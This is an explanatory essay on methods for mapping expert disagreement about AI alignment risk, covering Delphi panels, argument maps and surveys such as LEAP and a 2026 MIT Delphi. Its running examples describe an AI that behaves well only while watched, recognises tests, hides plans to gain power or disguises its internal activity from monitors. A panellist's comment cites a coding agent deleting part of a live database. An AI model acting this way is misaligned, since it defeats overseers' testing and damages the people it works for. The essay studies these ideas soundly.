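# Structured methods for mapping expert disagreement on AI alignment

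## What alignment experts disagree about and how disagreement is measured

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced systems are to pursue unintended goals, how bad the results would be, and what companies and governments should do about it. Researchers have tried several structured methods to locate these disagreements. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. An argument map is a diagram that shows claims and how they are linked by support, objection or conditional probability. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose tests together that are relevant to their dispute. A deliberative poll surveys a sample of people before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion.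 Opinion clustering groups people by how they vote on many short statements.

One claim can serve as a test case for all five: "An AI trained by present methods to outperform human researchers would pursue goals its developers did not intend." The claim does not specify when such an AI will arrive, so someone who thinks it is fifty years away can still have a view on the claim.

### The spread of views in 2026

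Many of the current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. About once a month, its members answer five or six forecasting questions and write out their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same people each month may help to tell real changes of mind from noise.

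In any such panel, the experts who respond may not represent those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement for directing resources toward improving the world, made up 14% of the experts LEAP invited but 28% of those who answered. The definition of these ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the aggregate results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can correct only for recorded traits.

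In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They did this for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, and the chance by 2030 at 0.08% and 1%. For a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the forecast was 62% by 2050. None of these questions separates misalignment from other causes. For the smaller event, forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical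 infrastructure.

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

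The 10% and 25% estimates answer different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how far apart two camps are. Permanent disempowerment need not kill anybody, and the LEAP figures are conditional on a particular pace of progress, while the Summit figures are not. The Summit also drew people who had mostly concluded already that existential security deserved their time. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are hard to compare for similar reasons. The Summit's median date was 2033, for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 among LEAP experts, for the date when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI had arrived.

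### Words, facts, arguments and values

Some disagreement is about what words mean. One Summit respondent declined to call a future "disempowerment" as long as reflected human preferences kept a major influence on it, even if no humans of the present kind were around. Another wondered how far most people control their own time even today. Two people who expect the same future could easily give very different estimates because they define the term differently. In the test-case claim, the ambiguous phrase is "goals its developers did not intend". A system that has learned to flatter the people who grade it has such a goal in a weak sense, while one that hides its plans from them to gain power has one in a much stronger sense. An expert who thinks the first nearly certain and the second unlikely would not know how to answer until someone defined the phrase.

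Experts who agree on the meaning can still disagree about facts, such as whether developers would notice the unintended goal in testing or could train it away. LEAP's panellists had such a factual dispute in the risk wave. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of the population, since some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. For those forecasters, the political response to a warning event may well be a crux, meaning a claim or future event that would change their view of the main question if settled.

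Experts can also agree on the facts but differ over how much weight an argument deserves. The usual argument for the test-case claim has several steps: training rewards behaviour, many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training, and a capable system might behave well only while its developers are watching. No single observation covers all of these steps. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, discusses a forecasting study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The concerned group was more willing to rely on many-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use. Further experiments on AI systems would not obviously close this gap, because the two groups differ over what should count as good evidence.

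Experts who agree on forecasts can still disagree about what to do, because their values lead them to weigh the outcomes differently. Two experts could both estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe in a rapid-progress world and disagree about whether to slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives an idea of the benefits a slowdown might sacrifice. Its forecasts for rapid progress include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate and a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

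It is hard to be sure that a dispute is about values. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and members of the American public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The two groups' forecasts of growth and labour force participation differed only modestly, yet 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The groups may want different things from an economy, or they may hold different beliefs about side effects that the survey did not cover.

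### What an average hides

Most reports on expert opinion give the median, the interquartile range, or both, and either can mislead. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from a quarter of the way up the sorted list to three quarters of the way up.

If ten experts all give the test-case claim a credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) of 10%, their mean and median are both 10%. If five experts say 1% and five say 19%, the mean is still 10%, and so is the median, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, although nobody in this group believes 10%. The interquartile range distinguishes the two groups, since it is zero points wide for the first and runs from 1% to 19% for the second. But a third group of twelve experts, split evenly between 1%, 10% and 19%, has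 the same mean, median and interquartile range as the second, even though four of its members answered 10%. Determining whether a distribution has two peaks therefore requires the full set of answers.

The Summit survey has examples of this. The interquartile range for existential risk was 14% to 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a secondary cluster at 50% and above, and nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. These high answers pull the mean nine points above the median. The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into the problem of misaligned AI taking over, on a scale from −2 to +2. The mean was close to neutral, at −0.14, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer.

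The institute's write-up of LEAP's risk wave gives medians for the catastrophe questions but not the spread of forecasts. A median of 10% by 2100 could therefore come from a panel that broadly agrees or from one split into two groups with very different forecasts.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

Even the full set of answers doesn't show how sure each person is. Ten economists might all predict 2.5% growth while each regards anything from 0% to 5% as possible, or each might be nearly sure of a different number. Disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, studied professional forecasters of the euro area economy and found no economically significant relationship between the two. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* argues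 roughly that anyone who has to act on an average forecast needs to allow for both disagreement and individual uncertainty.

LEAP separates them by asking, on many questions, for three numbers: a median forecast, a low figure that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 75% chance of falling below. The analysts fit a probability distribution to each expert's numbers and pool the distributions. Suppose somebody now picks an expert at random and then draws an outcome from that expert's distribution. If *Y* is the outcome and *I* the expert, the law of total variance gives

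Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*]).

The first term, the average of the experts' variances, measures how uncertain the experts are individually. The second, the variance of their expected values, measures how much they disagree with each other.

Murphy and colleagues give the example of forecasting the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, with a quarter of the experts giving medians of 9% or less and a quarter giving medians of 30% or more. The typical expert's own low and high figures were 9% and 28%, so that expert's uncertainty was about as wide as the gap between experts. Of the total spread in forecasts, 53% came from individual experts' uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between experts. Across all questions of this type in the first three waves, the shares were 49% and 51%.

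That even split was found in forecasts of adoption, investment and benchmark scores, and it does not carry over to the risk wave. Applying the method there calls for caution because it can understate disagreement about rare events. A catastrophe either happens or does not, so a person who gives it probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For the ten experts, half of whom answer 1% and half 19%, the average variance within people is 0.0819 and the variance between them is 0.0081. Disagreement thus makes up only 9% of the total, although half the group thinks the event is nineteen times as likely as the other half does. For rare events, the ratio between the answers is a better measure of how far apart people are.

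### Whether experts differ over the pace of AI or its effects

The same mathematics can identify the source of a disagreement as well as measure its size. Karger and colleagues used it to study why economists disagree about AI's effect on the economy. They attribute to Cunningham the view that economists differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. To test this, they asked 69 economists for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for economic forecasts both overall and under each scenario. They then merged the slow and moderate scenarios and divided the variance in the forecasts into four parts. For growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 2030, the shares were as follows.

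| Source of variance | Each economist's own doubt | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Difference between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for very little of the variance in economists' GDP forecasts (the figure at the bottom right), while disagreement about what happens to growth at a given level of AI capability accounts for 16.1%. Other outcomes follow the same pattern. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about pace accounts for 0.2% of the variance and disagreement about the effects of a given capability level accounts for 39.7%. For GDP, though, more than 80% of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

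There are two reasons to treat the 0.3% figure with caution. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may have imagined different AI systems under the label "rapid", in which case some disagreement about capabilities has been misclassified. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect. The economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 16.8% to 60%, and the merger counts any consequences of that disagreement as differences within a scenario. However, median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%, so the correction for merging them is probably small.

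The median economist expected growth of only 3.3% even with rapid progress, compared with 2.5% overall. When people think a scenario would change little, their disagreement about its probability can hardly affect the forecast. Disagreement about pace could well matter more for catastrophic risk than for GDP, since LEAP's median expert judged catastrophe five times as likely by 2100 in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. This issue doesn't arise for the test-case claim, which is conditional on the capable AI already existing.

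### Ignorance that one probability cannot express

All these measures accept the experts' probabilities as given. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks this is often a mistake for AI risk. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. The evidence firmly supports only one in six, because just one face is known to have a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six, because all three unseen faces might have one too. A single probability doesn't separate the randomness of the roll from ignorance about the unseen faces.

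In the mathematical theory that Lohn draws on, Belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert's position then consists of three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The ordinary probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

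The sceptical and concerned groups' estimates of 0.1% and 25% are 250 times apart, yet both groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. Suppose the sceptics assign 0.0005 to evidence for catastrophe (Belief), 0.4995 to evidence against it and 0.5 to what they do not know, while the concerned group assigns 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. These numbers reproduce the two estimates, although the groups differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe and how much they think they do not know. The example is hypothetical, since nobody asked the groups the extra questions, and Lohn infers from the reasons they gave that they probably differed in Belief too. He recommends asking separately in future how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

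Lohn acknowledges that the approach has drawbacks. Forecasters have practice in giving probabilities but hardly any in giving Belief and Plausibility. Standard rules for combining experts' estimates can also give very different results. If two independent experts admit no ignorance and put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as a form of ignorance, gives 32%.

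The two extra questions are useful even without the combining rules. Suppose two experts both assign the test-case claim a probability of 25%. One has studied the matter closely and finds the evidence three to one against the claim. The other has seen little evidence, also three to one against, and thinks almost everything relevant is still unknown. A survey that collects only probabilities would record them as agreeing.

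## How Delphi panels work and what they found on AI risk

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the early 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they gave their aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

An early Delphi panel of seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold difference. After further rounds, the range narrowed to 167 to 360, about a twofold difference, though the estimates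 have never been tested.

### The case for keeping experts apart

Advocates of Delphi panels start their case with the problems of meetings. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) worried about dominant individuals, off-topic talk, and pressure to agree with the group. Seniority and confidence can count for more than they should, and someone who has defended a number in front of colleagues may be embarrassed to give it up.

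Dalkey (1968) explained in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that Delphi has a feature aimed at each of these problems. The organisers do not attribute answers to anyone, so an argument from a graduate student looks the same as one from a famous professor. They control the feedback, which keeps out the digressions. They calculate the group's opinion as a statistic from the individual answers, so nobody has to give in for the group to have a result.

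These features are useful in AI alignment because the field is small, several prominent researchers have published their own probabilities of catastrophe, and many experts work for companies with a commercial interest in the answer. An employee of such a company can give an anonymous panel an estimate that she would hesitate to give under her own name.

Repeating the questions lets people correct mistakes. Two experts may differ only because one misread a definition or missed a relevant finding, and a second round lets her fix that without harming her reputation. Dalkey found that answers usually start far apart and move closer together with each round. This could happen because people learn from each other's reasons or because they drift toward the middle simply because it is the middle, so convergence alone is weak evidence that the method has worked.

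### One round, step by step

In the usual arrangement, described in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), a small monitor team designs a questionnaire, summarises the replies and writes the next one. Suppose such a team asks nine experts about the test-case claim, that an AI trained by present methods to outperform human researchers would pursue unintended goals. Each expert privately writes down a credence. From lowest to highest, the answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%.

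The team then calculates the median, 30%, and the interquartile range, 10% to 60%. In Helmer's version of the method, described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the team invites experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. Here, those are the four experts who answered 2%, 5%, 80% and 95%. The expert at 2% might write that developers can keep training a system until their tests find nothing wrong. The expert at 95% might write that a system able to outperform human researchers could also recognise a test.

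The team sends both arguments to all nine experts, without names, along with the median and the range. Everyone then answers again. An expert at 40% who had never considered that a system might recognise when it is being tested may well raise their estimate, while one who had already allowed for this has no reason to change theirs. Helmer's version used four questionnaires, each asking for a more refined answer. It could also include subsidiary questions and give some experts' opinions more weight than others'.

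People with unusual views are often the quietest in a meeting. Helmer's procedure helps bring out their views because the organisers specifically ask outliers for their reasons, and everyone else has to read them. But an outlier who does not want to write an explanation can avoid it by moving their answer into the range.

Many studies called Delphis leave out parts of this procedure. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe an ideal in which the rounds continue until the answers are fairly stable. In practice, organisers often fix the questions in advance, stop after one or two repetitions and ask for a single number with no written justification. Experts on such a panel learn what the others think but not the reasoning that might give them good cause to change their minds. Linstone and Turoff called Delphi "more of an art than a science" and declined to open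 their book with a detailed definition, because at least one of their contributors would have violated it.

### Variants that do not aim for consensus

Dalkey and Helmer wanted the conventional Delphi to produce a consensus, but Murray Turoff designed a variant, the Policy Delphi, for cases where a consensus would be of little use. *The Delphi Technique*, a later review of the method, describes the Policy Delphi as a search for the strongest opposing views on an issue. The panel should include informed advocates of each side, who rate each policy option separately for desirability and feasibility. They also rate how important each argument is and how confident they are in it. For instance, if two panelists disagree about whether to pause AI development, their ratings can show that both would like a pause but only one thinks governments could enforce it.

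The IDEA protocol drops the requirement of consensus in a different way. The letters stand for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". Experts first research a question and answer it privately, giving the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, usually along with their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They then see everyone's answers without names and, unlike in a classical Delphi, discuss them with a facilitator's help. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these.

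When experts talk, they discover much sooner that they have read a question differently, but talking also brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi was designed to remove. The private second estimate partly protects against this pressure, since an expert who kept quiet in the discussion can still disagree in her answer.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used the IDEA protocol for its models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. These models divide an attack into steps, and experts estimate how much an AI system with a given level of skill would improve the attacker's chance of completing a step. The protocol suits narrow quantities like these. It would be harder to apply to the test-case claim, because there is no agreed way to break that problem into steps.

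### The 2026 study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest Delphi on AI risk so far, run from MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance.

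Saeri and colleagues recruited participants through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could track the response rate only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, national policymakers and risk managers from large companies among the participants. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% (nine people) at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America.

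The panel assessed 24 types of risk from an existing taxonomy, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and misalignment. For nearly every question, experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. This gave 125 potential raters for misalignment and 120 for dangerous capabilities, but 34 for environmental harm. The rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that differences between risk ratings may partly reflect differences between the groups of experts who gave them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially concerned about their own areas, and some may have entered their field because of that concern.

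To rate a risk's severity, each expert distributed 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who was certain of substantial harm would put all 100 points on that level. One who thought negligible and catastrophic harm equally likely, with no chance of anything in between, would put 50 points on each. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, both experts have an expected severity of 3, so a survey that asked for a single rating could not have distinguished their views.

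The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in any of ten areas, including rights, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to judge it by the worst one.

Each expert filled in the distribution for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Before revising their answers in later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

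### What the panel expected from misalignment and dangerous capabilities

With business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The table shows the average for misalignment and for four of the risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
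| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The order of the rows is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) includes the averages of three of the other four risks and nearly includes the fourth.

The categories overlap too much for the fourth row to be read as the experts' estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The study defined misalignment as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. "Dangerous capabilities" covered skills such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, whether the harm came from a malicious user, an accident or a misaligned system. An expert who fears that a misaligned system will design a pathogen could reasonably count the event under either heading. So neither percentage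 gives the total risk from misalignment, and the two cannot be added.

The figures are also far higher than those in other surveys, mostly because they count a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. LEAP's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress was for the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with similarly strict definitions produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They describe the percentages in their own study as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

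A more awkward problem is that the experts may have compared the harm with different baselines. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may have become associated with risks that already existed. One panellist had raised nearly the same problem during the study, in a comment on unequal performance across groups, by asking whether harm meant an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. Another panellist wrote that the environmental risk was severe before AI and that AI adds a significant portion. Two experts who expect the same future could therefore give very different answers if one counts all the harm and the other counts only what AI adds.

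The second column of the table is lower than the first in every row, and the same pattern held for all 24 risks. Risks that started high fell the most in percentage points. Saeri and colleagues point out that this may reflect better remedies, remedies already on the way, or more room to fall. Comparing proportional cuts adjusts for the last of these. The mitigations cut the estimated catastrophic risk by more than half for competitive dynamics, nearly half for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and about two fifths for power centralisation. Among the five risks in the table, the experts thus seem to have been least hopeful about reducing power centralisation.

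How reliable this result is depends on what the panellists took "pragmatic mitigations" to include. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they thought a specific budget or policy would anchor the answers. One panellist, writing about misalignment, expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress and from rules that force companies to adopt basic internal security. Others doubted that current pragmatic approaches would be enough. These experts may disagree about how well the same measures work, or they may have imagined different measures.

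### What counted as consensus

The experts rated vulnerability (who is exposed to a risk) and responsibility (who should deal with it) on scales from 1 to 5. The paper's main text defines consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. The supplement has the same 90% condition but sets the second threshold at more than 50%, and the chart labels give only the 90% condition.

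The difference could change a result. Suppose 100 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for misalignment, and 55 answer 4, 20 answer 3, 18 answer 5 and 7 answer 2. The median is 4, and 93 answers are within one point of it. These experts have reached a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's. The paper does not say how many of its ratings fall between the two thresholds, so it is hard to know whether the discrepancy matters much.

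The experts agreed far more often about extremes. Among the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, 81% met the standard for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Some of this gap may come from the rule itself. A median of 5 on a five-point scale is possible only if more than half of the experts answered 5, so it automatically meets the supplement's second condition, while a median of 3 may not. The 90% condition instead favors a median of 3, because it permits three answers around that median and only two around a median of 5. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with a measure that treats all parts of the scale alike.

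Saeri and colleagues applied none of these rules to severity, because they judged that a consensus threshold made little sense for whole probability distributions. They reported averages instead, including an average estimate of a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. They claim consensus only on who is vulnerable and who is responsible.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed most about the tails of the severity scale. Their expected scores clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". This disagreement was larger for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems, which have no historical record, than for risks such as cybercrime.

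The paper's confidence interval, which is 9.5 points wide, gives a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed about dangerous capabilities. An interval that wide implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of experts. If between 70 and 120 experts answered, the standard deviation is between 20 and 27 points, about as large as the average answer of 21.5%. Because answers can't be below zero, a spread this wide probably means that many experts were well below the average and a minority were far above it.

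The written comments on misalignment suggest why. One expert doubted that AI systems were yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another extrapolated from benchmarks that systems could by 2030 complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought it quite likely that such a system would be misaligned without anyone noticing. A third expected a growing number of narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or user engagement, rather than a single superintelligence. This expert explained that a single superintelligence would be either aligned or catastrophic, which puts the points at the two ends of the distribution, while many small misalignments put them in the middle. The disagreement over whether the danger comes from one very capable system or from many weaker ones is close to a crux.

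Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' disputes over responsibility as largely normative and those over vulnerability as largely empirical. Most experts assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One compared the developers to social media platforms, which can do far more about misinformation than the individuals who share it. Another, writing about discrimination, compared them to knife manufacturers, who would make only blunt knives if they had to answer for every stabbing. These two experts could agree on every fact about how AI systems cause harm and still disagree about who should be held responsible.

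The panel disagreed about priorities. All the experts, whatever their field, could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Specialists gave the severity ratings, so the gap may mean that people outside a field worry about different things from those inside it.

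In one case, the panel's ratings mostly revealed a fault in the questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of their ten areas of harm included AI systems as possible victims. Some experts rated harm to the systems, and others rated harm to humans who might make bad decisions because they wrongly believed the systems could suffer. A survey without written comments might have missed this difference and reported the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant. The researchers left the ratings out of the main charts and warned readers against that interpretation.

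Saeri and colleagues conclude that these are "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves", and they suggest adversarial collaboration as a possible next step. Their conclusion seems right for responsibility, since another round of histograms is unlikely to settle how much blame belongs to the maker of a tool. It is less obvious for severity, where three rounds could in principle have brought the tails closer together. The main text gives no figures for how much participants' answers changed between rounds, so readers cannot tell whether the disagreement in the tails persisted after participants considered each other's arguments or whether few of them engaged with the arguments at all.

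Some comments show how individual experts responded to what others had written. After reading the others' comments, one expert changed the vulnerability of education to multi-agent risks (risks from AI systems interacting with one another) from "minimally" to "highly", citing, among other reasons, that schools vary widely in their technical resources and hold sensitive records on students. Another read the comments on unreliable AI systems and still thought that companies deploying them are extremely vulnerable because they depend on suppliers.

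Panellists also exchanged arguments about misalignment. After a summary of the comments reported the view that AI lacks true goals, one panellist replied that this took the word "goals" too literally, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while carrying out a task it had set itself. The panellist argued that the deletion was the AI's goal and conflicted with a human goal, even if it was unlike a human intention. The published comments do not show whether the sceptics accepted this.

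### What a Delphi would return on the test-case claim

Panelists in a Delphi on the test-case claim would probably have the same dispute over the word "goals" in the first round. That would be useful because the monitor team could then split the claim into a weak version (any unintended goal, such as flattering graders) and a strong one (hiding plans to gain power) before asking again.

Suppose the nine experts from the earlier example now answer both versions. For the weak version they might say 60%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95%, 95%, 97% and 99%, with a median of 90% and an interquartile range of 80% to 95%. For the strong version they might say 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% and 80%, with a median of 10% and an interquartile range of 3% to 50%. In this invented case, the part of the original disagreement that was about wording has gone away, and the rest is easier to see. Six experts think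 the strong version unlikely, two think it likely, and one puts it at 50%.

The monitors would also have a page of reasons from each side, showing that the expert who answered 1% trusts developers' tests and the expert who answered 80% expects a capable system to recognise them. But they would not know how much of the gap between 1% and 80% comes from the tests. The first expert might go up to 60% if she learned that the tests were useless, or she might stay at 1% because she also doubts that training produces hidden plans. To find out, the monitors would have to ask her for a second probability, assuming the tests don't work.

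## How argument maps locate disputed premises

An argument map breaks a conclusion into the claims it depends on, so that people who disagree about the conclusion can see which claims they dispute. Asking an expert for a second probability, this time assuming that developers' tests don't work, is a first step toward such a map.

Advocates of mapping point out that a single probability can hide a disagreement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for a probability on each, and he collected the answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Two reviewers arrived at the same overall probability of catastrophe, 2%. One, Wallace, gave only a 10% chance that the relevant AI systems would be feasible by 2070, but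 a 95% chance of serious failures if the earlier premises held. The other, an anonymous software engineer, gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. Evidence that AI was progressing faster than expected should raise Wallace's estimate a great deal but barely change the engineer's.

### Three kinds of map

The simplest maps contain only words. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS), which sorts a discussion into issues (questions), positions (possible answers) and arguments for or against those positions. For the test-case claim, one issue might be "Would developers notice unintended goals in testing?" An argument for answering "no" is that a capable system could recognise a test. That argument raises a new issue, whether researchers could prevent that, so the map grows as people object. The debate website Kialo uses a similar tree, with a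 thesis at the top and pros and cons beneath it, each of which can have its own pros and cons.

A tree like this keeps each objection next to the claim it concerns, but gives no rule for deciding which claims survive. Phan Minh Dung supplied such rules in 1995 with a theory that ignores what arguments are about and looks only at which ones attack which. Take three arguments:

- (a) The tests found no unintended goals, so there probably are none.
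- (b) A capable system would recognise the tests and behave well during them.
- (c) Researchers could read the system's internal activity and see that it had recognised a test.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so c is accepted and b is rejected, and a is acceptable again because c defends it. Suppose someone replies that a system able to recognise tests could also disguise its internal activity, which means b also attacks c. In Dung's theory, a set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks everything that attacks one of its members. The largest admissible sets are now {b} and {a, c}. Each is a coherent position, and the people who hold them disagree about whether b or c defeats the other.

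Neither of these forms includes the probabilities a map needs to record how confident people are. If a conclusion requires two premises, its probability is P(first) × P(second | first), where the vertical bar means "given". A Bayesian network extends this to claims with several causes. Arrows run to each claim from its direct causes, and a table lists the claim's probability for each combination of those causes being true or false. A single cause, such as how seriously governments take AI risk, can then affect many later claims. However, somebody has to fill in the tables, and a claim with only three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities.

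### From a diagram to a model

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches to help researchers identify and discuss their disagreements. One hypothesis is that the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single goal-directed agent. People who accept this are more likely to think that a single mistake could be fatal, and so to want something close to a proof of alignment. People who instead expect a large collection of specialised AI services can be more relaxed about correcting mistakes as they appear. Another hypothesis is that capabilities will jump suddenly, which affects the same choice because it would leave less time for corrections.

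The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", and the diagram has no numbers, so two researchers could use it to find a question that divides them but not to calculate how much that question matters. Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises they thought uncontroversial among safety researchers. Readers said that the map also did not cover when general AI would arrive or whether developers would be careful by default, and Cottier agreed that the second was a real crux. A missing arrow can mean a weak relation rather than none. When another reader suggested a different link, Cottier explained that it was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

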